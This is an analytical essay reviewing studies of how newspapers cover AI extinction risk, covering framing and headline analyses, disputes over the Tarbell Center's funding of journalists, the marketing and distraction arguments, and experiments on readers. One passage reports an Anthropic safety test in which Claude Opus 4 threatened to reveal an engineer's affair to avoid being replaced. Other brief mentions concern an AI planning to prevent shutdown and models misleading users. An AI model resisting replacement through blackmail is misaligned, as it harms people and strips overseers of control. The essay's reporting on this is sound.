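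*Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester press release, describes an article by João Magalhães and Rik Smit on AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. Magalhães and Smit call the coverage a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI, and journalists take part in the story as well as narrate it. Writers in all three newspapers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change.

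Comparing AI to nuclear weapons brings to mind rival powers and inspectors, so it suggests a treaty but also a race that one's own side must not lose. Comparing it to climate change suggests damage that builds up slowly while an industry profits from it. The climate comparison also lets sceptics dismiss AI warnings as more climate alarmism, as Fox News hosts did in 2026. Neither comparison captures the distinctive part of the argument for extinction risk, which is that an AI could make plans to stop people from switching it off.

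Magalhães and Smit conclude that the three newspapers presented AI as unavoidable but with an uncertain outcome, rather than simply hyping it. Magalhães thinks this served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for "radical resistance". He concedes that the companies can push AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid, so the newspapers were not entirely wrong. But a sense of inevitability affects which remedies seem reasonable. Yudkowsky's proposal for a worldwide halt, for example, makes sense only to a reader who thinks AI can be stopped.

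### Headlines after ChatGPT

Danger was much more prominent in British headlines in early 2023. Roe and Perkins examined headlines about AI from the first five months of that year, and Horváthová reports that the most common theme was "impending danger", with 248 headlines, or 37 per cent of the total, which implies a sample of about 670. The period includes that spring's warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and others. Some of these headlines may have been about dangers that were not existential, such as the use of chatbots for fraud.

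*An Alien in the Newsroom* compared headlines about AI from before and after ChatGPT's release. It covered one national and one regional newspaper from each of Britain, Spain, France, Germany and the United States, between June 2022 and May 2023. The number of headlines rose from 273 in the first six months to 1,409 in the next six. Negative sentiment rose by 59 per cent and positive sentiment fell by 26 per cent.

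The researchers also scored each headline for "AI anxiety". They first listed features that might make AI seem like an alien force beyond human control, such as making AI the subject of the sentence, giving it human verbs, referring to the future and asking a question. They then combined the nine most useful features into one score. The average score rose by 11 per cent overall, but it rose by 61 per cent in the regional newspapers and fell by 7 per cent in the national ones.

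The drop in the national newspapers is surprising given Roe and Perkins's result, but the score does not measure danger. A headline such as "Will ChatGPT write your wedding speech?" has several of the features but describes no danger. The features were also not very consistent with one another. Their internal reliability was 0.59 out of 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The rise in the regional newspapers starts from a small base, because all ten newspapers together had published only 273 headlines before the release.

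### Five articles read closely

Horváthová's thesis is the only one of these studies devoted to existential risk. She searched British newspapers from the six months after ChatGPT's release and found 196 relevant articles in 33 publications. Most mentioned existential risk only in passing. She chose five for a critical discourse analysis, in which the researcher examines a text's wording, sources and social setting for signs of whose interests it serves.

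The *Daily Mail* asked whether "we" were creating a monster that would enslave people, and ended by suggesting that AI development should stop altogether. *The Independent* reported the extinction statement in 439 words, relying on its signatories and not questioning their motives. *The Times* ran an article by two Oxford professors on six ways to contain AI, and also warned against too much regulation. In *The Guardian*, Stephen Marche, who later panned Yudkowsky and Soares's book, called talk of extinction silly and a form of advertising for AI companies. The Scottish *Herald* briefly mentioned an "existential threat" before turning to the prospects of Scotland's life sciences industry.

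Horváthová noticed that the articles devote little space to how an extinction might happen. Typically the writer reports an influential person's warning, then moves on to jobs, China or regulation. A count of frames would miss this, because it could give the *Herald* and the *Daily Mail* one mark each for an apocalyptic frame. The reliance on influential people also suggests a change since Zai and colleagues' sample, in which journalists supplied most of the apocalyptic frames themselves, whereas in 2023 they could quote Hinton or Sam Altman. But the two studies used different methods, and five articles are too few to establish a trend.

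She also found that the articles cited only men from rich countries. All five mentioned people or institutions that she links to effective altruism, but none mentioned the movement itself, which tries to do the most good with its resources and has taken a strong interest in AI risk. Some of these links are doubtful. For example, she names Nick Bostrom as the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which he was not.

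Horváthová says that she holds left-wing views and opposes talk of distant AI catastrophes. Another reader might find less to object to in the same five articles. Her conclusion that British coverage was alarmist fits the *Daily Mail* better than *The Guardian*. She also chose the five articles for their variety, so they cannot show which kind of coverage was typical.

### Why the studies disagree

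A newspaper might print the headline "Could AI wipe us out?" above an article about a program that answers customers' letters. The article begins with a famous scientist's one-sentence warning, explains at length how the program saves a company money, and ends by noting that the program makes mistakes.

Different methods would produce different but accurate descriptions of the article. A researcher who reads only headlines would record danger, while Vicsek and colleagues would probably say that benefits dominated. Nguyen and Hekman's software would find none of the four risks it searches for. Zai's coders would record one apocalyptic frame, one about economic benefits and one about technical uncertainty. Horváthová's search for existential risk would also have returned the article.

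The studies also cover different years.

| Study | Material | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Hekman | 3,098 articles | January 2010 – May 2021 | Increasingly critical |
| Zai and colleagues | 1,588 articles | November 2020 – November 2022 | Mostly favourable |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles | July 2021 – June 2022 | Cautious, with little hype |
| Magalhães and Smit | Three newspapers | June 2020 – September 2023 | AI inevitable, outcome open |
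| *An Alien in the Newsroom* | 1,682 headlines | June 2022 – May 2023 | More negative |
| Roe and Perkins | About 670 headlines | January – May 2023 | Danger the leading theme |
| Horváthová | 196 articles, five read closely | November 2022 – May 2023 | Alarmist |

Most of the evidence of calm or favourable coverage comes from before ChatGPT's release, and most of the evidence of alarmed coverage comes from the six months after. Vicsek and colleagues' article was published in January 2026, but it describes newspapers from before most people had used a chatbot. None of the seven samples includes coverage after September 2023, so they cannot show how the press framed Coxon's resignation or whom it quoted.

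Researchers also disagree about what counts as positive coverage. Vicsek and colleagues count an AI system's failures as a drawback, so an article that calls AI clumsy and overrated makes the coverage look more negative. Zai and colleagues treat such failures as neither for nor against AI. The same article would reassure anyone worried about extinction, since a clumsy system is less likely to take over the world. A newspaper could therefore become more critical of AI and less alarming about extinction at the same time.

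"Hype" is also used inconsistently. Vicsek and colleagues use it only for extravagant hopes, though they note that others also write of "doomsday hype", which combines great confidence in AI's future powers with predictions of catastrophe. Marche was complaining about this second kind when he said he thought a company's talk of extinction advertised how powerful its product was. On that view, an article about a machine that could kill everyone is evidence both that the press hypes AI and that it is alarmist.

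Some measures also depend on a view of how dangerous AI is. *An Alien in the Newsroom* defines AI anxiety as a wrong idea of what AI is and can be, and gives as an example Yuval Noah Harari's warning that an "alien intelligence" might destroy civilisation. If Harari is right, some of the headlines with high scores were accurate, and a high score does not reliably indicate distorted coverage.

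## Who supplies and pays for the coverage

In 2018, researchers at the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, found that nearly 60 per cent of British articles on AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites this figure to argue that industry tends to lead the reporting and that journalists often accept claims about AI at face value. Reporters who accept a promised cure for cancer at face value may also accept a prediction of extinction, so it matters who makes the predictions, how they reach the press and who pays.

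### How a warning reaches the press

AI companies supply some of the most alarming material themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4 with a long report on its safety tests. In one test, set in a fictional office, the model read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if he went ahead with the replacement. The result was real and newsworthy, but Anthropic had designed the situation, run the test and decided what to publish, and few reporters had the time or skill to repeat it.

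Companies and researchers can also choose which reporter hears first. In 2024 TIME covered a paper on the world's AI chips that the researchers had shared only with TIME. In August 2026 the magazine ran a cover story that, Jacobs and Altman told their staff, drew on "unprecedented access" inside OpenAI. Such access gives readers facts they would not otherwise get, but it also gives the magazine a reason to stay on good terms with the company. TIME still ran its cover story on insiders' warnings, including one from an OpenAI employee, less than three weeks later.

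An open letter gives every outlet the same story on the same day. The extinction statement of May 2023 was short enough to print in full, and hundreds of people signed it, so each newspaper could pick the name its readers knew best. Jacobs (2023) recalls that days later *Time* put online a cover about whether AI could mean the end of humanity. Magazines usually plan covers further ahead than that, so the statement probably made the cover timely but did not prompt it.

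Resignations are useful to reporters because they provide a new event and a named person for a story about an old argument. Fortune (2024) described Miles Brundage's departure from OpenAI as the latest in a string of exits that year, many of them "explicitly or likely" related to safety. The "likely" cases are inferences, since people often keep their reasons for leaving private.

After Jacob Coxon explained his resignation in a post on X, demand for stories rose. Brett Neely, who edits AI coverage at the American broadcaster NPR, told Rose (2026), in *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story*, that the resignation had changed the pace of his work and increased interest among listeners and NPR's own programmes. He did not think it had changed how NPR covers AI. The post also led to some slower reporting that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would have suggested. A week later, Neely was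 editing a basic conversation about why people fear for humanity and how much of the talk was hyperbole. One of his reporters also looked into the outside evaluators whom the two companies had said they would admit, and the evaluators said they get too little time to test models.

A new book gives the press a publication date and authors who want to be interviewed. Before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares asked supporters to preorder it, because preorders help a book get onto the best-seller lists.

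Campaign groups sometimes help with coverage that a reporter initiates. In *TIME Keeps on Slipping into the Future*, a former arena rigger who campaigns against AI says a *Time* journalist contacted him in January 2026. He was interviewed while in New Orleans with the Future of Life Institute, and he later appeared on the magazine's cover.

Once a story is in the news, a few experts judge it for everybody else. On 9 September 2026 the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton about Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent, and he called it "not unreasonable". According to Ball, the presenter could only reply "Wow. Oh my god." Ball also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who is unhappy with who was treated as an expert in the coverage. She says that critics were ignored or put in a "sceptics box". An economist or a historian of technology could have questioned the parts of the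 estimate outside Hinton's field.

Alarming stories can also attract many readers. Freethink collected examples from 2023. A *Guardian* writer said that his article on the worst AI might do had five times as many readers as the one on the best, and Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared. Writers like to share their successes, so these examples do not show that the average warning is popular. The journalist Timothy B. Lee says that outlets also produce shallow or sensational stories because they take fewer resources.

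### What industry sources usually talk about

Most industry-supplied coverage is unrelated to extinction. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies of AI in the news by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" and a steep rise in the volume of coverage. He also cites a Canadian study that found the press treated AI more as business news than as science and rarely quoted critics. Most of this research predates ChatGPT. Nielsen acknowledges that there is plenty of sensational coverage of killer robots, and that British headlines about newer systems have alternated between promise and danger.

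These findings fit the explanation that the press repeats what prominent people in AI say. For years those people mostly talked about products. From 2023 several of them also talked about extinction, and reporters covered that too. The findings don't fit the idea that a lobby warning of AI doom has been directing the coverage, at least before 2023.

### The Tarbell Center

For about a decade, rich donors who feared existential risk mostly tried to persuade elites. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants aimed at elite institutions, and that AI safety groups have only recently turned to social video. The donors' best-known link with newsrooms is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit that Cillian Crosson founded in 2022.

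Tarbell mainly funds fellows, who train for ten weeks and then spend nine months in a newsroom. Hosts have included Bloomberg, *The Guardian*, NBC News, *Time*, *The Verge* and the *South China Morning Post*. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, 2025) lists stipends of 60,000 to 80,000 dollars, and up to 110,000 for experienced applicants. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tarbell also gives grants for individual pieces of reporting and publishes *Transformer*, a newsletter about AI.

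Much of the money comes from people who worry about AI. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* also names it as the newsletter's main funder. The Washington Examiner reports that the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists eleven funders, including the foundation of Robert and Virginia Shiller.

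On a fundraising page, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism lists journalists' scepticism about "societal-scale risks" among the reasons critical stories go unreported, and says it would like every major newsroom to have a team that understands those risks. It also says that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write, and that it chooses fellows for their journalism and their understanding of AI, regardless of ideology. All of this could be true, but if Tarbell's selectors believe that well-informed people worry about AI, they will tend to see worried applicants as well informed.

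Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* argues that whoever decides which grant proposals deserve thousands of dollars has editorial power, even if they never touch the text. That is right in principle. The judges listed by Creative Writing News include an editor at the *Wall Street Journal*, but also the editor of *Transformer*, who works for Tarbell. However, Dossier does not name any inaccurate articles. Its average of $7,600 an article also makes the grants sound more like bribes than they should, because a grant can cover any cost of the reporting as well as the journalist's time (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications*).

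In autumn 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. This was a clear conflict of interest because the story mentioned the Future of Life Institute, which helps to fund Tarbell. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained privately and that NBC then added a disclosure. Crosson replied that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. NBC should have disclosed the funding from the start, but the findings may still have been accurate.

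People at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media, the owner of *The Verge*, told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows, but would not discuss the arrangement on the record. A spokeswoman for Coefficient Giving, a former executive editor of *Time*, also denied that the group had any say in coverage. Tani credits the fellows with scoops, some positive about AI and some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He still thinks editors should hesitate before accepting journalists paid by a group with a point of view. His own outlet, Semafor, took a fellow in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

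It is much less clear that the money has changed the coverage. The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. But it did not compare them with articles by other AI reporters at the same outlets, who also write about safety and regulation. Most of its examples are harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes, cheating, the energy use of data centres and chatbots that enable eating disorders. Only one, about models that pursue their own ends while misleading users, is close to the argument for extinction risk.

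### The complaint about Time

On 4 August 2026, the Fox News article *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* (Briceno, 2026) accused *Time* and *The Verge* of not disclosing that a non-profit backed by an Anthropic investor funded their AI reporters. Townhall repeated the accusation against *Time* when the magazine published its cover story on 15 September. It wrote that two of the story's three reporters, Harry Booth and Billy Perrigo, had ties to Tarbell, and that *Time* had "reportedly" not told its readers.

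Tarbell's own page confirms part of this by naming Booth as a fellow it placed at *Time*. The page doesn't mention Perrigo, but it gives only examples, so his tie to Tarbell is neither confirmed nor ruled out. Booth's *Time* staff page describes him as a reporter in the London bureau. He was already writing for the magazine in autumn 2024, and a nine-month placement that began then would have ended long before the cover story. However, Tarbell has paid for some fellows to stay with their hosts for another year, so it is unverified who was paying him in September 2026.

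It is also unverified whether the article carried a disclosure. Townhall based its claim that there was none on a post on X, which also said that Moskovitz "controlled" Tarbell, though the evidence shows only that his foundation is Tarbell's largest donor. In 2025, Tarbell and the newsrooms replied about editorial independence in general, which does not settle these points. If Tarbell was paying either reporter, *Time* should have said so, as NBC eventually did. Failing to disclose this would not make the article wrong, and Townhall concedes that the concerns about AI may be well founded.

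The industry also spends on media, and on a larger scale. Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) covers OpenAI's purchase of TBPN, a daily technology talk show, reportedly for the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. By comparison, Tarbell was trying to raise an additional 6.4 million for its work in 2026. *Time* and Vox Media agreed in 2024 to license their articles to OpenAI. Jacobs and Altman announced a new forum in Washington for AI leaders, to follow events in Davos, Cannes and elsewhere.

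The head of Build American AI, a group linked to the pro-AI political fund Leading the Future, told *Transformer* that OpenAI was one of four entities that funded his project (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). Leading the Future denied that it or any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. *Transformer* belongs to Tarbell, so it also has a stake in this dispute.

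### Extinction warnings as marketing

Some critics think that AI companies want frightening coverage. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, lists four ways in which doomsday talk helps them. It exaggerates what their software can do, prepares the way for protectionist laws, distances executives from their own bad choices and distracts the public from other harms. The last of these is the distraction hypothesis. The marketing argument proper has four premises:

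1. A warning that AI could kill everyone implies that the company's AI is extraordinarily powerful.
2. Customers and investors want powerful AI, so the warning brings in money.
3. The company gains more this way than it loses through public fear and stricter rules.
4. Executives give the warnings for this reason.

The warnings plausibly make the technology sound powerful. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender's complaint about "unsubstantiated claims of power". Techdirt had already used Sam Altman as its first example of "AI panic marketing" in 2023, but Bode offers no sales figures and names no customer or investor persuaded by a prediction of extinction.

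It is harder to believe that the companies gain more than they lose. Tani describes OpenAI and its allies as trying to counter the media's negative portrayal of their industry, which would be odd if that portrayal were good for business. Perhaps OpenAI welcomes stories about how powerful its future products will be and dislikes stories about its lawyers. In that case, its complaint to NBC is little evidence of how it views extinction warnings, but the critics would still have to show that such warnings benefit the companies.

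In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) doubts that the race to build superintelligence began with profit. Torres was part of the movement behind that race for ten years and now opposes it. Torres says the founders of the AI companies wanted to create a utopia of posthuman beings spread across the universe, and that profit became a significant motive only after the release of ChatGPT. Torres calls this worldview TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies that include transhumanism and effective altruism.

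Torres exaggerates in claiming that every major company in the race emerged directly from this movement, since Meta began as a social network. But the fear of extinction is older than the products it supposedly advertises. Yudkowsky was writing about it in 2001. Torres does not find the founders' sincerity reassuring, and expects humanity to die out even if they succeed in building an AI that shares their values. Torres therefore criticizes journalists for reporting a sincere belief without explaining the worldview it comes from, whereas Bode thinks they fell for a sales pitch.

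### Rules that protect the leaders

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend 20 million dollars a year on safety tests. A company with revenue of 20 billion could easily afford this, but a start-up with revenue of 5 million would have to close or sell itself. If warnings of extinction lead to such a law, the biggest companies gain, whether or not the tests make anyone safer.

David Sacks, a technology investor who heads President Trump's council of science advisers, suspected something like this in September 2026. Formosa Deportiva's *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*, a Spanish version of a Fox News column, reports that he told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission to slow down, or that their motives were purely altruistic. The exemptions from competition law that Dario Amodei wants give some grounds for suspicion,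 because companies that can agree on safety standards may also find ways to keep newcomers out. But a company can want a joint slowdown and refuse to slow down alone without being hypocritical, because if it stops by itself, a less careful rival may take the lead.

Whether regulation helps the leading companies depends on its terms. A law that applied only to the largest training runs would burden those companies but not start-ups. The indefinite worldwide halt that Yudkowsky wants would preserve their lead, but it would also stop them from building the products their investors are paying for.

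Bode expects many protectionist AI laws in 2027. He wants regulators strong enough to hold the companies to account, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's remedy.

### Warnings from people with something to lose

Some warnings about AI risk come from people with AI to sell, but many come from people who left AI companies or oppose them, so marketing alone doesn't explain the warnings.

| Who warned | Possible benefit | Cost or risk |
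|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | His AI looks powerful; rules may protect his lead | A slowdown would delay his products |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic | Fame | His job and unvested shares |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly Google | Fame | His job |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly OpenAI | Readers for *AI 2027* | His job and, he expected, his shares |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Book sales, donations to his institute | Ridicule |

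When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, although he believed refusing would cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the shares. PBS News' *Current, former OpenAI employees warn company not doing enough* covered a warning about OpenAI from a larger group, some of whom still worked there.

Bode replies that Coxon had already made a small fortune. Townhall adds that in 2022 Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship from a programme it links to Moskovitz. Neither point shows that he made money by resigning. Bode also says Coxon believes that software has become sentient and is thinking about killing everyone, but Coxon's warning was about future systems.

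If Coxon and Hubinger are right that executives tone down their fear when they talk to the press, that also counts against the marketing argument, because a company using fear to sell its products would exaggerate it.

Even if warnings about AI risk benefit AI companies, the companies may be sincere, and the warnings could be true even if the companies were not. Critics often infer insincerity from the benefit, and then falsehood from the insincerity. A company that sells antivirus software benefits when people fear computer viruses, but the viruses exist whether or not the company believes its own advertisements.

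The three claims also need different evidence. Sales, investments and lobbying records can show whether AI companies benefit. Sincerity is harder to judge, because an executive who keeps building AI may not believe in the danger, or may believe that someone worse will build it if he stops. Whether AI could kill everyone depends on what future systems can do and whether people can control them. Studying the companies' motives or the sacrifices of the people who left cannot settle that question. Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but people have given up far more for beliefs that turned out to be wrong.

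## Experiments on what readers take from the coverage

Many critics of the September 2026 extinction warnings complained that they drew concern away from harm AI was already doing, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. Two political scientists have tested part of this hypothesis in large experiments and found little support for it. Smaller studies suggest that a warning can raise people's estimates of the danger, at least for an hour or so, but may be a poor way to get them to act.

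### What the critics claim

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), Natasha Lennard of the American news site The Intercept called tech executives' talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid known harms, whatever they really believe. She also found their timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

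The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, would rather people worried about fraud, child abuse images, copyright breaches and political deepfakes. He accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger meant what they wrote. But he cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert, who says claims about extinction may create a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it. Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) goes further, treating the threat of apocalypse as a tool for misdirecting both opposition and regulation.

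The worry that talk of existential risk distracts from other AI harms predates ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, which draws on interviews from before its release, one expert remarked that stories about superintelligence are vivid and easy to discuss, but that this does not make it the greatest risk. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued against "end-of-humanity hype" in Scientific American in 2023. The view also appears on the right. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* called films about an AI apocalypse an "unhelpful distraction" from threats to civil rights. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears about existential risk must not distract policymakers, although it did not rule out a catastrophe.

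These critics make different claims. One is that people who have just read about extinction might care less about biased hiring software. Another is that readers might care as much as before, while editors, funders and legislators give it less of their limited space, money and time. Truthdig adds that somebody wants this to happen. An experiment on readers can test only whether readers' own concern changes.

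*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the distraction argument into causal steps and questions each one. In one version of the argument, talk of extinction brought hype and investment, which then drew attention from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the investment, which is that ChatGPT impressed people. It accepts that talk of extinction could distract if it is very abstract, concerns only systems that do not yet exist and explicitly plays down current harms.

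### Three experiments with 10,800 people

In 2024, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments to test whether reading about AI's existential risks distracts people from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports the results. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

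In each experiment, one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's present dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in topic.

Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The researchers asked about three things:

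- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause the problem, or to be capable of causing it.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the problem is to occur within ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the effect would be if it did occur.

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning that they recorded them before collecting the data, so that they could not present a lucky result as the one they were looking for. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Even if none of the 69 effects were real, about three or four would have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, so Hoes and Gilardi also report p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

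The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
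| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If this had distracted them from present harms, the changes in the other rows should be negative. The only negative change was in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance.

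That fall did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one of each kind. Nationality may explain the difference, since half of the May participants were British and none of the June participants were. People who had just imagined extinction may also have thought job losses a smaller matter by comparison, without caring any less about them.

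The lack of a statistically significant result does not rule out a small effect. The published figures for June imply margins of error of about 0.3 points on the ten-point scale, so the experiment could have missed a fall of up to roughly 0.2 points in the ratings of immediate harm, but probably not a much larger one. The result is still strong evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people forget about bias and lost jobs.

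Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. Yet they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they took the question literally, since few things could matter more than the end of humanity. Some may have rated how serious each problem felt, or found the worst outcomes too hard to imagine.

Hoes and Gilardi may have found the opposite of distraction, since in February the existential headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm. Learning about one danger may have made the others more believable. The June results were in the same direction but too weak to confirm the effect. A post on the forum LessWrong, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, argues that worries about AI usually reinforce each other in this way. It also points out that Hoes herself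 called the existential threats "sci-fi doom", so she is unlikely to have been defending people who worry about them.

The experiments did not closely resemble ordinary reading. Participants read only headlines and opening lines, and no group read a headline about extinction alongside one about fraud, as they might on a real front page. The experiments also did not vary whether a warning dismissed present harms. According to the philosophical analysis, distraction is most plausible when a warning does so.

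The control group is another weakness, because people who read five headlines about extinction also spend a minute thinking about AI, and the control group does not. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, used a closer comparison. Some read one of three warnings, including Bill Joy's *Wired* essay, while others read a *Wired* article on AI that mentioned neither existential risk nor artificial general intelligence.

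Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, but their title is more definite. Hoes describes the results better in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

### Hearings, grants and newspaper space

Suppose a parliamentary committee has time for ten hearings on AI a year. After a wave of warnings, it gives four of them to extinction, which it had never discussed before. That leaves four fewer for fraud, surveillance and biased software, even though voters are no less worried about them. An editor with one AI reporter has to make similar choices.

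Hoes and Gilardi could not have detected this kind of distraction, because they questioned members of the public. The review article *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats their result as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but says the questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

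The actions of governments and funders after the warnings of spring 2023 provide some evidence of the warnings' effect. The warnings plainly did not stop American politicians from addressing present harms. In October of that year, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more speculative dangers. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections.

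Britain's AI Safety Summit that November is a better example for the critics. Three of its four round tables on risk covered topics connected with existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers replied that existing national and international processes were better suited to those subjects. That division of work is reasonable only if ministers give the other processes as much attention.

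Grants do not show a collapse either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, nearly four times as much per year. It also increased its support for the research institute that Timnit Gebru set up after leaving Google. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work focused on AI's present harms.

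This evidence rules out the strongest version of the hypothesis, that political interest in present harms and funding to address them disappear within months. It does not rule out a smaller effect. ChatGPT increased interest in everything to do with AI, so the grants might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Foundations also take months to decide, so some of the August grants may have been under way before the warnings appeared.

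Calling this a "distraction" also assumes that the attention belongs elsewhere. *Big bang, low bar*, which argues against this view, quotes a *Washington Post* article whose sources complained that people who fear extinction obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". Whether moving four hearings from fraud to extinction would be a mistake depends on how likely extinction is, as does the right amount of press coverage.

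### One article in four versions

Hoes and Gilardi compared different kinds of warning, whereas *From Skynet to Siri* (Obozintsev, 2018), a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, compared optimism with pessimism. Obozintsev edited a *New York Times* article about emotion-recognition software into four versions. In March 2018, 176 students each read one version and answered questions immediately afterwards.

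All four versions began by describing the software. The "social progress" version then described its benefits, such as better medical treatment, while the "Pandora's box" version described its dangers. For instance, an insurer might raise fees for customers who seemed depressed, or an employer might reprimand staff who looked bored. Another version included both the benefits and the dangers, and the last contained only the introduction.

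Presenting the benefits and dangers together produced more positive emotions in students, but this was the only effect. The benefits alone did not make them significantly more hopeful or enthusiastic, and the dangers alone did not make them more afraid. Obozintsev suggests that addressing people's concerns while presenting a technology favourably may effectively promote good feelings about it.

That could be true, but her evidence is weak. She tested more than a dozen outcomes, and the one positive result had a p-value of 0.03 without adjustment for the number of tests, so it may well be a coincidence. Each version had only about 44 readers, too few to detect a modest effect.

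Obozintsev also asked the students how worried they were that AI might threaten the existence of the human race, and the version of the article they read made no discernible difference to their answers. This is weak evidence about the effect of extinction warnings, because the "Pandora's box" version was about privacy and misuse. The students also already had ideas about AI. When asked what came to mind when they thought of it, they gave answers that reflected the killer robots and threatening computers of popular entertainment. A single article about insurers would probably do little to change impressions formed by years of films.

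### An hour with Nate Soares

A long, direct argument for extinction risk may be more persuasive. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took audience questions for another 13. Kestin objected, for example, that language models learn from human writing and might therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have.

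*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of a survey that 89 of about 180 attendees completed both before and after the event. Respondents estimated how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

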